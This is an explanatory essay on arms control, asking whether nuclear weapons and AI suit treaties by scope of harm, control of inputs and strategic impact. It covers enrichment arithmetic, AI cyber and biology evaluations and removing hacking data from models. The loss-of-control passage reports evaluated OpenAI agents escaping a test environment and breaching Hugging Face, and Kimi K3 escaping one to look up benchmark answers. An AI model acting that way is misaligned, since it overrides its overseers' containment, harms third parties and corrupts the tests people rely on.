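# Which technologies suit arms control treaties: scope of harm, control of inputs, and graded or binary strategic impact

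## What arms control treaties do, and three questions to ask of a technology

Arms control means agreed limits between states on the possession, number, testing, spread or use of weapons. States have agreed to limit nuclear warheads, poison gas, biological weapons, land mines and blinding lasers, but not most other military technologies. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, survey attempts since ancient times and conclude that arms control is an exception to the usual open competition between states.

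The explanation is partly political, but it also depends on what goes into the technology, how many peaceful uses it has, and how much a first crude version is worth to the state that gets one. Anyone judging whether a new technology is a candidate for a treaty needs to know how much those features explain. The current debate centres on two cases, nuclear weapons and general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). States have limited nuclear weapons, in one way or another, for more than half a century. They have no comparable limits on general-purpose AI, although several heads of AI companies have asked for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

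### Why enemies agree to limits

Until the late 1950s, most people who wanted fewer weapons spoke of disarmament, and both they and the military tended to see it as the opposite of defence policy. The American economist Thomas Schelling helped to change that. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), an essay first published in 1960, treated arms control as a form of military cooperation with a potential enemy. Two hostile states can both lose from a war that neither wanted, start one because of a false alarm, and waste money on weapons that cancel each other out. They can therefore gain by cooperating, even without trusting each other. Cooperation doesn't have to mean fewer weapons. If each side's missiles can survive a surprise attack, neither side gains much by striking first, so an agreement that made missiles harder to destroy might do more good than one that scrapped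 some of them.

Jervis explains the danger behind this reasoning in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991). If striking first gives a large advantage and both governments think war is likely, even a government that would much rather have peace has a reason to attack, because it expects the other side to attack if it waits. Its preparations alarm the other government, which then prepares too. Much of this danger comes from how vulnerable the weapons are to a first strike, which is one reason arms controllers have always cared about technical detail.

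In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the field its standard list of aims. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a specialist blog, quotes all three: to avoid a "war that neither side wants", to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of any war that happens anyway. The strategist Bernard Brodie doubted most of this. According to Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, Brodie wrote in 1976 that war between the superpowers was already extremely unlikely and that arms control could do little to change the odds. He thought that only very small arsenals would make a nuclear war much less destructive. He had most sympathy for the aim of saving money.

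Governments also value agreements for more everyday reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022), a catalogue for members of the US Congress, lists early warning of cheating, better knowledge of an opponent's forces and easier military planning. It also records the standing objection that a law-abiding state limits its own forces in exchange for a promise that others may break.

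### Five things an agreement can do

Scharre and Lamberth sort agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply, from access to the underlying technology through production and numbers to use in war. The list should also include testing, and Schelling's concern with surprise attack is a reason to add the exchange of warnings, for a total of five functions.

- Ban a weapon: the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention require their members to eliminate both kinds of weapon.
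- Cap numbers: New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, by the figures in NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026).
- Restrict supply: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states that began in 1974, sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive nuclear exports.
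- Restrict testing or use: a treaty of 1963 forbids its members to test nuclear weapons anywhere but underground, and a later one forbids the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently.
- Exchange warnings: since 1988 an agreement has obliged Washington and Moscow to notify each other before they launch a long-range ballistic missile.

One treaty can do several of these jobs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bans nuclear weapons for most of its members and forbids the nuclear-armed members to help others get them. It relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for safeguards, which are accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The NPT is the main instrument of nonproliferation, the branch of arms control that tries to stop more states or groups from acquiring a weapon.

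An agreement can also work without being a treaty. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the nuclear powers negotiating in Geneva had stopped testing for some time without a signed document or inspection rights. Each held back because it expected the others to resume testing if it did. Schelling saw this as genuine arms control and a clue to how more might come about. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, which shows how easily an informal limit can lapse.

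### What goes into a bomb and what goes into an AI model

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting atomic nuclei in a chain reaction, and very few materials can sustain an explosive one. The two that matter in practice are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, known as fissile materials. Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, describe these materials as essential to every type of nuclear explosive, from the first fission bombs to modern thermonuclear weapons.

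Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are both hard to make. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that a bomb needs. To raise that share, an enrichment plant has to separate atoms with almost identical chemistry and weight. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent, and weapons usually contain 90 percent or more. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a reactor has to make it by irradiating uranium, and a reprocessing plant has to extract it from the dangerously radioactive spent fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), which explains these steps, identifies the lack of weapon-usable material as the main constraint on building a bomb. World stocks of the two materials are small enough to estimate. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an international panel of independent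 experts, estimates that they totaled about 1,810 metric tons at the start of 2025, including the material already in warheads.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three ingredients of an AI model: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Algorithms are the training methods, and better methods achieve the same performance with less compute. Data is the text, images and other material the model learns from.

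The developer feeds the data through a network of many simple processing units. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the training program adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. The whole computation is called a training run, and developers measure its size in arithmetic operations. The largest had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> (a one followed by 26 zeros) by 2025. The main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Further training then refines the model for particular kinds of work.

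A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers in a computer file. Some developers keep the file on their own machines and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release. Copying the weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact, whereas the plutonium in one warhead is not available for a second. Running the copy still takes chips, though far fewer than training did.

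### Horowitz and Kahn's three differences

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, argue that the comparison between AI and nuclear technology is a bad guide to policy because it fails in three ways. They were responding to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had held up the IAEA as an example for AI, and to Sam Altman and others at OpenAI, who had called for an agency on the same scale.

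One question is the scope of harm, meaning how far a technology's dangers are concentrated in a few identifiable weapons rather than spread over many ordinary uses. Nuclear technology has civilian uses, but its most important application in world politics is a weapon. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity: people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Horowitz and Kahn expect most uses of AI to be commercial, or military without being weapons, such as software that helps officers make decisions.

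They also find AI less excludable, meaning that it is harder to deny others access to it. Fissile material is quite excludable, and they argue that AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest because a handful of firms dominate their design and production, but people smuggle chips, rival producers can catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

The last difference Horowitz and Kahn describe is in strategic impact. Nuclear weapons have a binary impact, meaning that almost all their value comes with the first acquisition. As Horowitz and Kahn put it, "you either have them or you don't", and even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. AI has a graded impact because its value rises with its performance, as it does for aircraft carriers or engines, and no single point marks its arrival. They allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond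 human ability, might have a binary effect by giving its first owner a lasting lead, but they regard the concept as ambiguous and unproven.

They therefore conclude that AI governance modeled on the nuclear nonproliferation regime is unlikely to succeed. They describe that regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They think export controls on AI can delay the technology's spread but not prevent it. They still think governance is possible, and would build it on existing institutions and technical standards.

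### From a failed analogy to a general test

Horowitz and Kahn offered these differences as reasons why one analogy fails, not as a test of which technologies suit arms control. Using them as a test needs separate support. Showing that two things differ in ways that matter to the policy in question is enough to defeat an analogy, but a test has to identify features that explain why states managed to limit some technologies and not others. It also has to work on cases that nobody had in mind when choosing the features.

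Nuclear weapons are a single case in which many factors coincided. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine Asterisk (2023), agrees that fissile material is the choke point for the bomb. But he argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons chiefly because most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided not to build them. Security guarantees from allies, the threat of sanctions and a growing norm against the bomb all influenced that decision. If he is right, control of fissile material is only part of the reason so few states have the bomb. Graded impact does not rule out a treaty either. Horowitz and Kahn list aircraft carriers among the technologies without binary impact, but the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited them. Graded impact may well affect which kind of treaty is possible, though.

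People can also agree on the questions and disagree about the answers. Robichaud thinks that compute is most likely the limiting factor for AI, and that the large server clusters needed for training can be found and watched. Horowitz and Kahn think the chip supply chain offers a temporary advantage. Asking the same questions shows that they disagree about how long a few firms will dominate chip production and how much that will matter as algorithms improve.

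### The order of the assessment

For someone with a particular technology in front of them, the work falls into four steps.

1. Name exactly what the agreement would limit.
2. Ask three questions about it. Is the harm concentrated in a few discrete weapons? Can anyone withhold the inputs? Does strategic impact come in a step or by degrees?
3. Ask whether each side could check the other's compliance without exposing secrets.
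4. Choose a form of agreement, from the five functions above, that fits the answers.

The technology has to be named precisely before asking the three questions, because the answers depend on what is named. A treaty to withhold highly enriched uranium is a serious proposition, but a treaty to withhold all uranium would be absurd, since almost all soil, rock and water contain a little. Similarly, Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible but see room for limits on specific ones. Diplomats seem to have reached a similar view. In November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The answers for that one use, in one kind of force, are quite different from the answers for AI in general.

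The answers to these questions are matters of degree. Fissile material is highly excludable, but Pakistan and North Korea still built bombs, so in practice excludability makes weapons slower and more expensive to build, not impossible. Treaties also vary in how well they succeed. Scharre and Lamberth note that even the best agreements have had violators, and that some held for years before technology or politics undid them. A technology that does badly on one question may still suit a modest agreement, such as an exchange of warnings, when a ban or a cap isn't achievable.

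A technology can do well on every question and still not be covered by a treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026, although missiles and warheads had not become harder to limit. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep to the central limits informally and that the United States let the date pass without replying, which left neither country under any binding limit on its deployed strategic weapons. On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026). In December, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) found that no negotiations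 were under way in any format.

Political change has also helped produce agreements. In 1991, Jervis attributed a run of unprecedented agreements less to technical breakthroughs or ingenious ideas than to changes inside the Soviet Union under Gorbachev.

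## First question: is the harm concentrated in a few weapons?

New START capped deployed warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. It did not cover reactors, enrichment plants or warheads in storage, which are also nuclear technology. The negotiators of every treaty choose what to cover, and the scope of harm depends on that choice.

### Naming the object

An agreement can apply to a weapon, an input, a facility, an activity or a use.

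| What the agreement limits | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon | Warheads | Drones that choose their own targets |
| An input | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| A facility | Enrichment plants | Very large data centres |
| An activity | Test explosions | Training runs above a set size |
| A use | Striking first with nuclear weapons | AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons |

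The answer for a single technology depends on which part of it a treaty limits. A ban on nuclear test explosions would barely affect civilian industry, but a ban on enrichment plants would cut off the fuel for most power reactors. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions would not inconvenience any business, while a cap on advanced chips would affect nearly every firm that rents computing power. The limits that are easier on industry also tend to achieve less. A test ban leaves existing warheads in place, and a rule about launch decisions does nothing to prevent cyberattacks.

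China's draft export controls of October 2026 try to single out narrow technologies within AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, but only restrict exports of tools that use AI to discover software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The distinction makes sense, since defenders need to find vulnerabilities as much as attackers do and few honest customers need new malware. But it is hard to apply to general-purpose coding models, which can do both jobs without being sold for either.

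### Tracing the routes to harm

The next step is to list the ways the technology could lead to serious harm and estimate how much each one depends on the object. A harm depends on the object if people who can't get or use it would be unable to cause that harm, or would find it much harder. The step after that is to estimate the civilian value that the limit would destroy.

This can be written as a rough sum:

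benefit of a limit = total, over all routes, of (expected harm along the route × share of that harm the limit would prevent)

Nobody can confidently fill in these numbers for AI, but the sum still shows why a technology with one dominant danger is easier to deal with. Negotiators can look for an object that blocks the dominant route and mostly ignore the rest. If a technology has six routes of similar size, completely blocking one leaves about five sixths of the danger.

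### Nuclear technology has one dominant danger

Nuclear technology can do serious harm in at least three ways: a state or group can explode a nuclear weapon, someone can scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives (a dirty bomb), or a reactor can release radiation after an accident or attack. A dirty bomb might make a city district unusable, and a bad reactor accident can empty the surrounding region, but a single warhead can destroy a city at once, and the nuclear powers have thousands. Nearly all of the expected harm therefore comes from warheads and the fissile material inside them. Limiting these would not prevent a dirty bomb made from stolen hospital equipment, which needs separate rules on radioactive sources.

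The civilian nuclear sector is useful but small. Nuclear power supplied 8.8 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Its share of total energy supply, which also includes fuel for transport, heating and industry, was 5.2 percent, according to DieselNet's report on the same review, *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) reports that nuclear output reached a record 2,702 terawatt-hours, but that nuclear's share of electricity has fallen from around 17 percent in the mid-1990s because total electricity supply grew faster.

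Even the nuclear power industry loses little from a limit on warheads, because power stations don't use them. A limit on highly enriched uranium would affect some research reactors and naval reactors, but ordinary power reactors use uranium that is much less enriched. Civilian losses become large only when a treaty limits enrichment plants, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

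### AI and cyberattack

The debate about AI covers at least six routes to harm: cyberattack, help with biological weapons, software that supports military decisions, autonomous weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and economic or political harm. The evidence is best for cyberattack, because testers can measure hacking on simulated networks without hurting anyone. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the share of apprentice-level cyber tasks models could complete had risen from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to half.

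In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of the two tests described in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code and measures how far it can turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The most capable models, with their safeguards switched off, reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

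The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, so by that measure the danger looks fairly concentrated. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that success was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models". The simulation is easier than many real networks, since nobody defends it and its designers deliberately left a way in.

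AISI has since built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes one with stronger security and no planted route. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, again with safeguards off, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. So the most difficult attacks do seem to require one of a handful of models at any given time.

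That handful doesn't stay ahead for long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on offensive cyber tasks as of July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, similarly places GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier.

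In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as those the leading models can. The newest closed models then exceeded that trend, so the gap in capability may be wider even if the lag in months is unchanged.

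Less capable models can already do damage. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examines the delay between when a security fix is published in a program's source code and when it reaches users' machines. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agreement that covered only the strongest closed models would not have applied to either case.

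### AI and biological weapons

A biological weapon requires knowledge, materials and laboratory skill, and AI affects the knowledge most directly. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) cite OpenAI's 2023 conclusion that GPT-4 could shorten research by finding obscure public information and putting it in terms a non-expert understands. They also cite exercises in which language models helped non-experts identify dangerous pathogens. They think nuclear-style controls are now inadequate because capable models can run on local hardware, where no company can see what the user is asking or enforce a refusal. They propose taxing developers according to the risk their models add.

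Later studies tested practical skill. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its partners published in 2025, contains questions about fixing problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent, against 22.1 percent for expert virologists answering questions within their own specialities. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site tested hands-on work in a randomised trial with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

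The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much models from late 2026 would help. Its results do suggest that lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle, which matters when deciding what a treaty should restrict. Every biological attack requires a pathogen and a place to grow it, but only some would involve an AI model, and the Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapon itself. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that more physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. The comparison is limited because a degree takes years and produces one expert, while a published model is available to everyone on the day of its release. Still, it is a fair reason not to attribute all the danger of biological weapons to AI.

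### Military uses, loss of control and social harm

Armies use AI for intelligence, logistics and equipment maintenance. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that open models a little behind the leaders may be good enough for most of this work. If so, a limit on the most advanced models would hardly affect it. A treaty could plausibly limit only a particular use, such as the role of AI in nuclear arsenals, which the American, Russian and Chinese governments were reportedly discussing in November 2026. Limits on use depend heavily on distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use.

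Autonomous weapons are the AI danger that most resembles a traditional subject of arms control. The harm comes through a physical weapon, and civilians lose nothing if armies give up drones that pick their own human targets. But concentrated harm doesn't make states willing to limit the weapons that cause it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones during international talks on autonomous weapons. Most of those drones have had human pilots, so the war is better evidence of wartime demand for drones than of the resistance a ban on autonomy would meet.

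Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they fail to stop it. Small incidents have already happened. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. A catastrophic version would presumably need a system that could outwit its operators for a long time, and only a few companies are likely to build the first one. A treaty meant to prevent this could therefore reasonably cover large training runs or the data centres that host them. But Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models at hacking,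 so milder forms of the problem are already spreading.

Economic and political harms from AI are not concentrated in a few weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* compares AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war, on the grounds that disruption would cascade through social systems instead of coming from a single blow. Its examples are disinformation, polarising social media algorithms and mass-produced fake media. These harms arise from ordinary, often simple products that millions of people use for legitimate purposes. Domestic law can regulate such products, but a treaty between military rivals has nothing obvious to count or ban.

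### Is AI "not a weapon at all"?

Horowitz and Kahn conclude in AI Frontiers that AI is "not a weapon at all" but a general-purpose technology. This is true of AI in general, and it is a good answer to anyone who argues for a treaty on the ground that AI is a new kind of bomb. But it doesn't settle whether a treaty is possible. Highly enriched uranium and enrichment plants aren't weapons either, yet both are central to nuclear nonproliferation.

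The claim conflates breadth of use with concentration of danger. Breadth is how many uses a technology has, and it determines how much people would lose if the whole technology were limited. Concentration is how much of the danger comes from a small part of the technology. Chemistry has countless uses, but states could still ban chemical weapons. AI might be similar. It also has countless uses, but its gravest risks may come from a few frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given time.

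The evidence that harm is concentrated in a few weapons is strongest for the most difficult cyberattacks. The idea is also plausible for catastrophic loss of control. For biological weapons, the answer depends on how much the latest models add to what a novice can do in a laboratory. The idea looks wrong for political harm and everyday military software.

Horowitz and Kahn also reply that if open models soon catch up, controlling a small set of companies would not limit the consequential uses of AI. The strength of this argument depends on the harm. Some harms require a fixed level of skill, such as an attack on a weakly defended company that does not improve its security. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and by July an open-weight model had completed it once in ten attempts, so a limit on frontier models would protect such a company for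 only a few months. Other harms require the attacker to be ahead of the defender. If defenders use the best available models to repair their systems, an attacker with a six-month-old model may find little left to exploit, and controlling the newest models remains useful for as long as the lag lasts. Lee's Firefox result shows that this can fail when fixes exist but have not reached users.

### Can developers remove the dangerous part?

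If developers could take the hacking ability out of a model and leave the rest, a treaty could require them to do so, and the breadth of AI's civilian uses would matter much less. Nuclear technology allows something similar, since an operator can dilute highly enriched uranium until it is useless for a bomb and still use it as reactor fuel.

Moonshot tried the equivalent with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, which it announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws late in training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding material.

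It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In each task, each model received the source code and compiled version of a program such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to gain the ability to run arbitrary code with the usual protections switched on. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent.

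Constantin gives Kimi K3's score on the same test as 33.3 percent, so further training had added about 57 points. Removing the cyberattack material reversed only about a sixth of that gain, although it doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5 to 19 percent. In December AISI found that the released model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model of June 2026, on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

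Moonshot's goal was more modest than making the model harmless. It said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and by its own count a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7 percent. The company also gave up little of the model's value. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. That may be part of the explanation, because a model that is excellent at finding out why a program fails will probably also be good at finding out how to make it fail.

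This is one experiment with one method, and a more thorough removal might do better. But it would probably reduce coding ability further, and it would not be permanent in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model on the missing material. Z.ai's experience also suggests that hacking skills are hard to separate. The company deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, and the model's skill at building attacks grew beyond what the company had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. For now, a treaty could not require developers to leave out the hacking part of a coding model.

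### Signs of a badly chosen object

A treaty's object is too broad when the exemptions matter more than the rule. Suppose a treaty banned AI that can find and exploit software flaws. It would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro even after Moonshot's removal, and probably every good coding model. Defenders would have good reason to ask for an exemption, since Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel. Software companies would ask for one too, because they need to check their own code. If negotiators granted both requests, almost everyone who openly used such AI would be exempt.

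An object is too narrow when a state could obey the rule and still cause the harm. Planning the evasion in advance is a useful test. Under a cap on the size of training runs, for example, a state could train a permitted model and then spend far more on running it. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual on cyber tasks. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Before late 2025, many models stopped improving early as the budget grew, so a larger budget mostly added cost.

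The same rule can be both too broad and too narrow. A cap on large training runs would apply to a large model intended for translation or drug research, but not to a smaller one trained specifically to break into networks.

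## Second question for nuclear weapons: can the material be controlled?

Limiting an input only works if people who want it can't easily get it some other way. Excludability, the degree to which governments can deny others access, is easier to judge in parts, and a yes to each of these questions makes control easier:

1. Is the input necessary, so that nobody can build the weapon without it?
2. Is it scarce?
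3. Do only a few producers make it?
4. Is it hard to copy, and are the machines that make it hard to copy too?
5. Can inspectors trace it?
6. Is it free of substitutes?

### What makes fissile material controllable

Nuclear weapons clearly require fissile material. In 1946 a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, how governments could control atomic energy. In their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), they were encouraged that nobody could make a nuclear explosive without uranium, since protection would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron would do. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) added thorium, which a reactor can turn into uranium-233, another fissile isotope. Once a state has the material, designing and assembling a bomb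 is relatively simple, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

Scarcity is less straightforward. Uranium ore is common, and fissile material is scarce only because it is hard to make.

Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and give off radiation. This helps inspectors most with material they already know about. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) attributes the past success of monitoring to the difficulty of getting the material and the visibility of large nuclear plants. A small laboratory can be enough to turn the material into a weapon, so inspectors who don't detect the material will probably not find the weapon either.

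A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, but a state that can't get highly enriched uranium can try plutonium, so controls have to cover both. New production methods could also get around controls on old ones. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* describes the long effort to enrich uranium with lasers. An American company gave up in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion, but in 2006 General Electric bought the rights to an Australian process. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI might help nuclear-armed states develop a pure-fusion warhead, which no state is known to have built and which would need no fissile material to set it off.

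Whether only a few producers can make fissile material, and whether others can copy their machines, depends on what the production involves.

### How enrichment and reprocessing work

Most modern enrichment plants use gas centrifuges. The operator turns uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a cylinder that spins at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. Molecules containing the heavier isotope, uranium-238, press harder towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine achieves so little, the plant passes the richer gas forward to the next centrifuge and the poorer gas back to the previous one, through a chain of hundreds or thousands of machines, as Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. Engineers call the leftover depleted uranium "tails".

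A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, behind heavy shielding. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous, and harder to hide than enrichment. It also requires a reactor, which uranium enrichment does not.

### The work behind one bomb's worth of uranium

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb. The figure is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy's figure for plutonium is 4 kilograms.

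Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The number of units depends only on the amounts of uranium and the share of uranium-235 in each, not on the type of machine:

separative work = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235, ln is the natural logarithm, and the amounts are in kilograms. The value function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one. The inputs below are for one significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment, starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the tails.

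| | Share of uranium-235 | Amount of uranium | V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 90% | 27.8 kg | 1.758 |
| Feed | 0.711% | 6,062 kg | 4.869 |
| Tails | 0.3% | 6,035 kg | 5.771 |

Getting 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 percent takes 25 / 0.9, or about 27.8, kilograms of product. Because enrichment doesn't destroy uranium-235, each kilogram of product requires (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218, kilograms of natural uranium. The enrichment takes about 5,360 separative work units in total, or 193 per kilogram of product.

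Now suppose the state starts from ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 5 percent. It needs about 530 kilograms of fuel and only 1,540 more units of work, because the fuel's producer has already done the other 3,820. So 71 percent of the work is done while the uranium is still far from usable in a bomb. Holdren gets the same percentage for a product at 93 percent. This is because enrichment is mostly the removal of uranium-238, and most of that happens early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. If the plant kept all seven, it would have to remove some 860 other atoms to reach 5 percent but only about 130 more to reach 90 percent. According to Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, about 99 percent of the work towards 90 percent is done by the time a stock reaches 60 percent, as part of Iran's had by 2025.

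Ore is therefore not the bottleneck. One significant quantity takes about six tonnes of natural uranium, while a large power reactor uses about 235 tonnes a year by Holdren's figures. A state with plenty of uranium can also reduce the enrichment work by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. FAS's *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* puts the work for the same 27.8 kilograms at only 1,328 units if the plant starts from 3.5 percent fuel and discards tails at 1 percent.

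The main obstacle to making weapons-grade uranium is enrichment capacity, and a civilian plant has a great deal of it. Holdren calculates that fuelling one large reactor takes about 146,000 separative work units a year, which about 2,900 modern centrifuges can supply. The same centrifuges, rearranged, could produce about 27 significant quantities a year from natural uranium. Controls therefore need to begin well before uranium reaches weapons grade.

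### The plan for international ownership

Lilienthal's group rejected the idea of letting every state enrich uranium under inspection, though it had started there. Peaceful and military work are the same for much of the process, so an agreement only to refrain from building bombs would depend on each government's good faith. The group cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, the main type of enrichment plant at the time, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. It doubted that capable people would want such dreary work. It also pointed out that inspectors can't search effectively for a kind of factory they don't know about.

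*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. The authority would also run the plants whose products could go into a bomb, and governments would lose the legal right to run such plants. This would make inspection much simpler, because finding a state-run enrichment plant would prove a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what the state intended to do with it.

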